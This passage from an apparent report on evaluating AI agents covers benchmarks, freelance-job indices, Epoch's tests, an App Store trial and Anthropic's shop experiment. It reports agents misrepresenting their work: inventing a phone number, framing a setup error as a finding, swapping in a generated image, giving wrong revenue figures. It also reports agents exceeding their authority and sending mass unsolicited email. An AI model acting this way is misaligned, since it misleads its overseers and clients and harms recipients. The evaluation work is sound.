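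Most of the unfinished projects stalled early. Opus 4.6 met less than 30% of the new requirements in 38% of its runs, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 65%. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents run into severe difficulty at the start. For the stronger models, a constant risk of failure explains the pattern equally well. Opus 4.6 met all the new requirements in 20% of its runs. If the risk were constant and 20% of runs reached the end, 38% would fail before the 30% mark, which matches the observed share. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives 47%, well below the observed 65%, so the weaker model seems to have particular trouble getting started. The comparison is rough because it uses the share of requirements met to measure how far a run got, and it rests on 60 runs per model.

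Agents often recovered poorly from errors. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and often found an agent making a superficial fix, running the same command, getting the same error and repeating this until it ran out of steps. Agents did much better when told what was wrong. Opus 4.6 solved 25% of the projects at least once in three independent attempts, but completed 55% by its third attempt when given the test results after each of the first two. More repair work also risked breaking existing features, which Opus 4.6 had done in 5% of projects after the second attempt and 10% after the third.

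The low pass rates on LongCLI-Bench are weak evidence about how AI systems do on ordinary programming, because Feng and colleagues ran Codex on about 1,000 assignments and workflows and dropped the ones it handled well. The models tested are also several generations old by late 2026. The gains from plans and feedback are more informative, because they were measured with the same model on the same projects.

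Similar failures appear beyond software. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. They found that agents get worse as their record of past work accumulates, that success on parts of a task doesn't reliably carry over to the whole, and that extra scaffolding doesn't consistently improve reliability. They also concluded that failures compound nonlinearly with length. This is compatible with either a constant or a rising error rate, because even if the chance of success at each step is a constant p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n, which is nonlinear. The papers go back to 2023, so some of the weaknesses they describe may have faded.

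### Learning during a long run

Agents can also improve as they work. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The tasks took experts an average of 57 hours each. An agent could run its own quick tests and submit its work to a separate judge, which returned scores or comments. Average scores rose throughout the 12 hours, following a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. Scores in 72-hour runs on a smaller set of tasks followed the same shape. One continuous run did better than independent restarts because the agent could learn from its earlier failures, and a longer memory helped it retain what it learned.

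This is consistent with METR's finding that success falls as tasks get longer, because *EdgeBench* measures how much of a fixed task an agent achieves with more working time, while METR compares tasks of different lengths. The EdgeBench curves also record the best score so far, which can't go down even if the agent later spoils its work. That is fair when the agent is writing a program and can keep the best version, but it would overstate the performance of an agent issuing the potter's refunds.

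### Checkpoints and independent review

The chained-step formula assumes that nobody repairs errors. A checkpoint makes repair possible by saving a tested version of the work that the agent can return to. In a project of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, an agent that works straight through succeeds 37% of the time. If it can attempt the whole project up to three times, with a test that recognises a good result, it succeeds 75% of the time. If it divides the project into ten equal stages, with a test after each stage and up to three attempts at it, it succeeds 99% of the time. Each failed attempt also wastes at most ten steps of work instead of a hundred.

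Even an imperfect reviewer lets an agent complete much longer chains of steps. If the reviewer catches nine errors in ten and the agent redoes those steps, the length it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to about 687. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't reject good work and that failures are random. Redoing the work doesn't help if the agent lacks a skill that the fourth stage requires, because it will fail there on every attempt.

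The reviewer's mistakes also have to differ from the agent's. A second copy of the same model may misread the instructions in the same way and approve the error. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, majority voting among several answers from one model improved results only marginally. A separate test of the result gives more protection, and *EdgeBench* keeps its hidden tests where the agent can't read them.

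But good tests take a lot of work. Feng and colleagues spent an average of 40 hours preparing each LongCLI-Bench project, including writing a worked solution and the tests, which is more than twice the time an expert needs to do the project.

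## Is the finished work good enough for the person who ordered it?

A hidden test can show that a program gives the right results, but not that another programmer will be able to maintain the code, and few automatic tests can check whether an advertisement looks professional. Several research groups have therefore had people judge agents' finished work by the same standard they apply to human work.

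### Code that passes its tests

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review on 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, with the software environment already prepared so that the agent could start at once. The agent never saw the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed them 38% of the time, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would predict.

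METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none was ready to add to the project as written. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of those four got part of the core function wrong. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting faults, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

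Fifteen solutions from one model are a small sample, and METR's staff were guessing at other people's standards. The two projects are also mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and testing, so a small business might accept code that their maintainers would reject.

### What the maintainers would accept

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, from three projects. They reviewed 296 contributions by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. The contributions addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. METR mainly sent the maintainers contributions that had passed the tests, and counted those that had failed as rejected.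 It also sent 31 that had failed, to check whether good work could fail the tests, and found that it had on only one of 27 issues.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so a rejection doesn't prove that the work was bad. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes a corrected rate of 50%. On average, the corrected rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and the raw rate was 35 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the issues, while the maintainers approved about 23% before the correction and 33% after it.

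The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the correction too small. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing solutions the year before. If maintainers had required tests, the gap would probably have been wider.

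METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, because each had one attempt and no chance to revise after review, whereas human contributors usually go through several rounds. Many rejections concerned code quality, such as failure to follow the project's conventions, and better instructions might have prevented some of them. Approval rates can also understate progress. Claude Opus 4 won approval hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were due to style alone, where the older model had failed the tests.

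The study gives little reason to think the gap was widening. The corrected approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### 240 freelance jobs

Open-source programming has unusually explicit standards. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a far wider range of work, using finished jobs bought from freelancers. The benchmark, a joint project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. Most came from professionals on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The professionals took an average of 28.9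 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and delivers its work without further contact. Three reviewers compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project with a detailed checklist, but found that a design could satisfy it and still look amateurish.

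In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The jobs it completed accounted for only 1.2% of the total price of all the projects, so they were cheaper than average. According to reviewers' written comments from about 400 evaluations, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent from one file to the next, with some deliverables counted under more than one fault. One client ordered eight minutes of video and received eight seconds. In other cases, a house changed its appearance between views, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch.

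A professional would notice most of these faults by looking at the result. Mazeika and colleagues say many failures occurred because the agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means moving around a 3D model or using a page. The agents did better on jobs that were mainly text, sound or a single image. They produced acceptable sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

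### From 2.5% to a reported 41.3%

The table gives the highest automation rate at four points, with the number of projects each percentage represents.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (press report) | 99 |

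The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a slightly higher early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. The November figure comes second-hand from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site that cites the leaderboard of that date. The article also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

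If the report is accurate, the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance. With 240 projects, the sampling error on a rate of 41.3% is about six points either way. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which could be chance.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025, because the test conditions changed too. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) reports an original budget of at most $30 per project. By July 2026 the cap was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip where the work needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They ran in Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that developers use every day, with an added tool for operating graphical software.

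The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it approves the work or the money runs out. No older model in the July results was tested under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model rather than elicitation. The same doubt applies to the November figure, because Welingelichte Kringen mentions a budget for each job but doesn't give the amount or describe the scaffold.

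The reviewers' task has probably also become harder. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the original study, but nearly every deliverable was then a clear failure, which made agreement easy. At a success rate of 41.3%, many more cases are likely to be close. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced reviewers and giving them more time. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, which may be too short to find a fault that the client would discover after a week of use.

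Outsiders can check little of this themselves. The developers keep 230 of the projects private so that nobody can train a model on them. In Epoch AI's directory of benchmarks, the entry *Remote Labor Index* has the label "Not enough info" instead of a verdict on quality.

### When an attempt is worth paying for

Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much money agents could save. For each project, they take the professional's price or the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI version, whichever is lower, then calculate how much this reduces the total cost of all the projects. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew beforehand which jobs the agent would get right.

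A client who doesn't know this has to try the agent first and hire the professional if it fails. Let H be the professional's price, c the cost of one attempt by the agent, and p the chance that the attempt is acceptable. The expected cost of trying the agent first is

c + (1−p)H,

which is below H only if c is less than pH. At the average project price of $633, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time is worth trying if an attempt costs less than $100. Fable 5's cap of $150 was above that, although many of its runs may have cost less than the cap. With a success rate of 41.3%, the limit rises to $261. For a project at the median price of $200, the two limits are $32 and $83. These limits assume that the chance of success is the same at every price, and that the client can recognise bad work without spending any time on it.

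### A judge that is too easily pleased

Checking takes time, and the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judge from a leading AI model. The judge opens the agent's work and the professional's in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human reviewers' 3.3%, then used it on two newer models.

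| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's rates are 2.9 and 2.3 times those of the human reviewers, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order, so it could help a developer compare two versions of an agent. A client who relied on it to accept work would have paid for more bad jobs than good ones. OpenAI reports a milder problem with GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, where the automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

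The Center's explanation is that a judge needs the skill with professional software that the working agents lack. One project called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude, untextured model. A judge has to open and inspect the model to notice the substitution.

The AI critic may also have contributed. The newer agents revised their work until the critic approved it, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones that AI reviewers miss. If the four earlier agents had no such critic, the judge's threshold was set on work whose faults were easier for the judge to detect.

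### Jobs that take people longer

The Center for AI Safety also compared each model's success rate with how long the professionals took. The rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas on METR's tasks it falls steadily. The Center therefore decided not to estimate a time horizon from the index.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but in minutes they could finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so a longer task usually means more of a similar kind of work, whereas a longer project in the freelance index is often a different kind of job.

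Longer projects could still be less likely to succeed within each kind of work. For example, if agents are good at programming and bad at music, and most of the long projects are programming, the overall success rate could stay level even if success falls with length in both. The three models in the July results completed between 15 and 38 projects each, which is too few to test this across 23 categories.

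### Epoch tries to automate its own work

The people who run the index don't know the freelance clients, so the reviewers have to imagine what a reasonable client would want. Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) applied the standards Epoch expects of its employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The work included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles.

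Each task has a rubric, a list of what the finished work must get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues still say that if an employee had submitted the work, a manager would have rejected it or sent it back on every task.

A model can meet most of a rubric and still almost never finish a job. As with a chain of steps, an agent that meets each of ten independent items 65% of the time meets all ten about 1% of the time. Real rubric items aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, so a score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done. For example, the models were good at proposing research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

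One mistake can also undo otherwise sound work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't check the settings would be misled.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement, much as in METR's tests of judgement. In one task, Fable 5.1 had to design a chart after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Its chart had so much information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one.

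Epoch dropped a more basic chart task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task is small, but the people who need the charts use them. Dropping it also lowers the average score, because the remaining tasks are the ones the models can't yet do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, its scores will understate how much of its work AI can take over.

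Newer models still fell short a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance across many benchmarks.

### Partial credit on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it published its own comparison on the benchmark's partial-credit measure. It reported that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

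A model can earn more partial credit than another without finishing more assignments. For example, a model that meets 80% of the requirements on every assignment scores 80% but completes none of them. A model that meets all the requirements on seven assignments out of ten and none on the other three scores only 70%, though it completes seven. OpenAI's 5.5 points therefore can't be compared with an automation rate, which counts only complete successes.

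The two scores also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's is an average over all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. If Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, the missing nine could move its score by up to 3.7 points in either direction. That would not reverse the order, but it could remove most of the lead.

OpenAI also reported a result on a stricter test, a set of legal assignments called Harvey LAB-AA. A submission passes only if it meets every requirement, and a material error such as an invented citation brings the score to zero. The company says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. This comparison is closer to what a client needs to know, but it doesn't show how often either model passes. The rates could be 10% and 4%, for example, and a law firm would still have to check every document from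 both models.

### Why the measures disagree

GPT-6 Astra has results on three very different sets of work.

| Work | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' 507 simulated business tasks | attempts that pass an automatic check | 58.3% |
| Epoch's 11 office tasks | rubric items met | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index, 240 freelance projects | projects that human reviewers accept | 20.8% |

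The models' ranking also changes. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, which would put GPT-6 Astra within a point of Fable 5.2. On the freelance projects, Fable 5.2 reportedly succeeds about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the mix of tasks. The freelance index contains a lot of visual and audio work, which requires an agent to operate graphical software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Li and colleagues' tasks require an agent to follow a written policy and change the right records. No mix of tasks is neutral. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the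 strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate.

That choice is reasonable for tracking the strongest models but poor for estimating how much of today's work agents could do. Someone who wants to use an agent needs results for their own kind of work, because a model with a good average can still be weak in one field. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx overall, yet Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

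The freelance index excludes work that involves talking to the client, working in a team, waiting for results or doing anything physical, so an automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that agents can do 41.3% of remote work. Most of the projects with known dates are also up to five years old, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* finds that clients are changing what they order.

Reviewers for the freelance index compare each deliverable with a professional's, but a real client might accept worse work if the price is low enough. The potter might choose a plain logo for €5 over a good one for €200, while the reviewers would count the plain one as a failure if it was much worse than the professional's. Maintainers may be harder to please than most buyers because they will have to look after the code for years.

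How much an agent knows about the job depends on who prepared the test. In the freelance index, the person who did the original job supplied the brief and files, so these contain what a professional needs. METR checked that its 18 tasks required no private knowledge. Epoch's tasks require the models to gather some of the context themselves, as employees do. Ordinary clients often leave things out. The potter may ask for "nice product pages" without saying that every photograph should show the whole handle, and an agent may do exactly what she wrote and still disappoint her.

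Such misunderstandings are usually easy to correct in conversation, but the AI systems in METR's studies and the freelance index couldn't talk to the client. More of their work would probably be accepted if they could. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than twice as many of Feng and colleagues' software projects when it received the test results between attempts. People also depend on revision. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches when they reviewed them afresh, although the projects had previously accepted all of them.

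If the potter sees the finished site and decides she wants a darker background, that correction doesn't count against the agent, because no freelancer could have known her preference. But many of the corrections needed in METR's first study were avoidable, because the agent could read the projects' rules on documentation and formatting. METR's staff looked for five kinds of fault and found at least three in each of the 15 solutions they examined, so one short remark would not have made any of them acceptable.

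## What happens when an agent works with live services, customers and money?

Agents working on the freelance projects received all the files they needed and never had to open an account, spend a client's money or wait for a reply. Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluations, which include these parts of a job. Researchers give an agent one long, real task, or a few, and closely examine what it did. The agent might run a shop with paying customers or take an app through Apple's review.

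### What counts as open-world

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely.
- **Human intervention:** whether people may step in when an incidental obstacle stops the agent.
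- **Method of evaluation:** whether the verdict rests mainly on the logs, the full record of the agent's actions, or on a single score.

Whether an evaluation counts as open-world depends on more than one dimension. Anthropic's C compiler project counts, even though the agents worked in a sandbox cut off from live services, because it was one long task that people examined in detail. The freelance index falls in between because it has long projects and human judges, but also 240 tasks and no live services.

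### An app in 45 minutes, a decision in ten days

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of these evaluations called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In CRUX #1, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The app could be simple, because the researchers mainly wanted to test the work around the coding. The agent had to set up the certificates that identify an app's developer, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers. It used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that supports long-running tasks, and had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

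The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to decide, and the app is now in the store. An agent ten times as fast would have saved about 40 minutes, or 0.3% of the total time.

Waiting also accounted for most of the cost. Of about $1,000, the agent spent $25 on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had decided. The researchers had set the scaffold to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the usual thirty, which at first cost $35 an hour. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, passed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut the total cost tenfold. The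 ten-day wait is harder to shorten because it depends on Apple.

People intervened five times during the run.

| Reason | Interventions | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor login | 2 | No |
| The researchers had to approve the public release | 1 | No |
| OpenClaw crashed and needed a restart | 1 | No |
| The agent couldn't find login details it already had | 1 | Yes |

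(Kapoor and colleagues list three reasons for the four unavoidable interventions. The table assumes that Apple's block accounts for two of them.)

The avoidable intervention was only a suggestion from a team member to reuse the login details, after which the agent found a stored key that let it resume checking without signing in. The researchers acknowledge that treating the crash as an outside fault was a judgement call. Even the unavoidable interventions matter to a client, because the project would have stopped without someone to approve a login or restart the scaffold. With the same agent, the potter would have to stay reachable for ten days even if the agent made no mistakes.

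The agent made one other error, which the researchers found only when they read the logs. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. An invented answer can improve the agent's score under such a rule, so a low count of interventions means little unless somebody also checks the logs.

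The app also has a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, which met the researchers' criterion for success, but a paying client might well have sent it back. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the trial doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

### How much one run can show

After a single success, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because people could use similar agents to flood the App Store with poor apps. Setting up the computer and accounts took the researchers about eight hours, more than ten times as long as the agent spent building and submitting the app. For a developer with one simple app, that could cancel out much of the time saved, but a spammer would do the set-up once for hundreds of apps and might not mind if half of them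 failed.

One success is much weaker evidence of how often the agent would succeed. At 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Ruling out rates below 74% would take ten successes in a row and cost about $10,000. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that results can vary more between runs than between models, which makes such trials poor for ranking models.

Nobody can repeat the trial exactly, since Apple may change its procedures and a later agent may find the published account of the first run online. The researchers released the full logs so others could at least check their interpretation of what happened. But logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and a single pass may miss something important. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators now rely on other agents to search large volumes of logs,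 and that these agents need testing too.

Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone, so CRUX #1 records each intervention and the reason for it. Most earlier trials reported less. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of the cost alongside the result.

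### Running a shop

Unlike publishing an app, running a shop has no clear end, because the shop has to keep serving customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius had to manage the stock and set prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

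The first phase of the Project Vend experiment lasted about a month and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The shop lost money because the agent sold goods below cost and gave too many discounts. Anthropic employees, who were the shop's customers, talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock list now always showed what each item had cost. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a week any more.

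Anthropic switched to newer models during the experiment, but the tools, instructions and customers' behavior also changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic considers one of its most effective changes to be requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. The agent's prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic employees who bought from the agent had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

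The agent still handled unusual requests badly. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, the agent was ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Wall Street Journal reporters, invited by Anthropic to test the system, persuaded it to give away stock.

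Many of these customers were trying to fool the agent, and the potter's customers would probably give it less trouble. But when a shop is open to the public, it takes only one customer to discover that the agent will accept a false claim, and others can copy the trick.

The improved profits also depended on human work. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agent got into difficult situations with customers. It couldn't make payments itself, so a person had to check each purchase. The agent couldn't have done the physical work, but many of the interventions with customers were avoidable. The second phase is therefore good evidence that an agent can source and price products at a profit, but it doesn't show that one can run a shop alone.

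According to Kapoor and colleagues, Andon Labs has since begun a third phase with higher stakes. A Claude-based agent called Luna has a three-year lease on a physical shop and has to hire employees, design the brand and make a profit.

### What a simulated business leaves out

Andon Labs also has a simulated test called Vending-Bench. A simulation is cheaper to repeat than a real shop and can give every model the same conditions, but its designers have to anticipate what might go wrong, and they would be unlikely to include an illegal onion contract. In another incident at the office shop, employees were naming the shop agent's manager, which was also an AI agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". The shop agent then announced that Mihir had been elected the real chief executive. Anthropic says it set up the shop partly because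 simulations miss this sort of event.

Simulations can still test problems that a small office shop rarely presents. In CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, an agent runs an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with no customers and $1 million, and it has to pay costs immediately but may not see the benefits for weeks. It also has to infer customer satisfaction from signs such as cancellations and complaints. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and that a simple set of rules with no AI did better than nearly all the models.

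This is consistent with the profits in Project Vend, where the agent sold snacks and small goods to colleagues in an office, with people there to help. The CEO-Bench agent had to plan product development, advertising and server capacity far ahead. A good result in one of these businesses is little evidence of how an agent would do in the other.

### Several agents on one project

Dividing a project between agents can speed it up, but the agents then have to coordinate. AI Village, run by AI Digest since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat. It sets them open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, organising an event in person or starting a newsletter. AI Village costs about $50,000 a year.

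According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary of its results, the agents built word games and launched a newsletter on Substack, and the models of late 2025 could keep working on a goal for several weeks. But the agents repeatedly made up facts, got stuck in unproductive loops and struggled with basic tasks that involved clicking through websites. They also tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which shows that a group of agents can do harm through the volume of its activity even when it accomplishes little.

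Agents have had trouble with websites in other tests too. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, on three pieces of his organisation's work. One was moving an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. The agents partly succeeded but failed at basic operations on the screen. Kapoor and colleagues report that the time horizon for such visual work was 40 to 100 times shorter than for work done through text. A model with a text horizon of 12 hours would therefore have a visual horizon of 7 to 18 minutes. Newer models have probably improved, judging by their results on visual freelance projects.

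Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a clearer problem with coordination. In January 2026, its engineer Wilson Lin set hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to build a web browser in one week. At first the agents had no hierarchy and only two or three did effective work. Lin then organised them into one. The experiment suggests that adding agents helps little until someone has worked out how to divide the job.

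A hierarchy can also fail if the manager has the same weaknesses as the worker. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and control discounts. The new agent used the same underlying model as the shop agent. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which may have offset much of the money saved on discounts.

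Cash's reports were also unreliable. One message gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remainder of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic eventually stopped this with stricter instructions. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

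A third agent, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let the shop agent concentrate on food and drink. An agent that only writes product pages might help the potter more than a manager agent that supervises a copy of itself.

### A compiler, a browser and a web framework

Agents have achieved their most impressive results on large software projects, where they can test their work and don't have to deal with customers. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions a computer can run. The table compares this compiler with Cursor's browser and with vinext, a new version of the web framework Next.js that an engineer at the internet company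 Cloudflare made with Claude. All the details come from Kapoor and colleagues' survey.

| Project | Time and cost | Results | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks, about $20,000 | Passed 99% of a demanding test set from GCC, an established compiler. Compiled the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL | Less efficient than GCC with GCC's optimisations turned off |
| Cursor's browser | 1 week, $10,000–50,000 | Over a million lines of code. Displayed simple websites | Far from ready for everyday use |
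| vinext | About 1 week, $1,100 | Covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers, with builds 4.4 times as fast | Security weaknesses |

In all three projects, the agents were copying something that already existed. An agent writing a new C compiler can look up what the language requires and compare its results with GCC's. Tests like GCC's also let agents find and fix errors without waiting for a person, much as checkpoints do in a chain of steps. This is a large advantage over the potter's shop, where no test can show whether customers will like a product page.

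The vinext project had even more to build on. Next.js came with its own tests, and an existing tool called Vite supplied much of the functionality. The project cost about an eighteenth as much as the compiler, but the better starting point is only one possible reason. The Cloudflare engineer worked with the agent throughout, while Carlini mainly monitored his agents, and the programs differ in size and difficulty. Comparing the two costs therefore doesn't show how much good tests are worth.

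Tests also miss qualities that nobody has written a test for. The compiler could translate the Linux kernel correctly and still produce inefficient code. Once it reached about 100,000 lines, attempts to fix bugs began to break features that already worked, a problem that Feng and colleagues also found in much smaller projects. The first complaint on the compiler's public issue tracker is that it couldn't compile "Hello world", usually the first program a beginner writes. A user of Cursor's browser reported that it failed to build, with 32 errors. The user's own computer may have contributed to either problem, but people expect finished software to work on computers other than its developer's.

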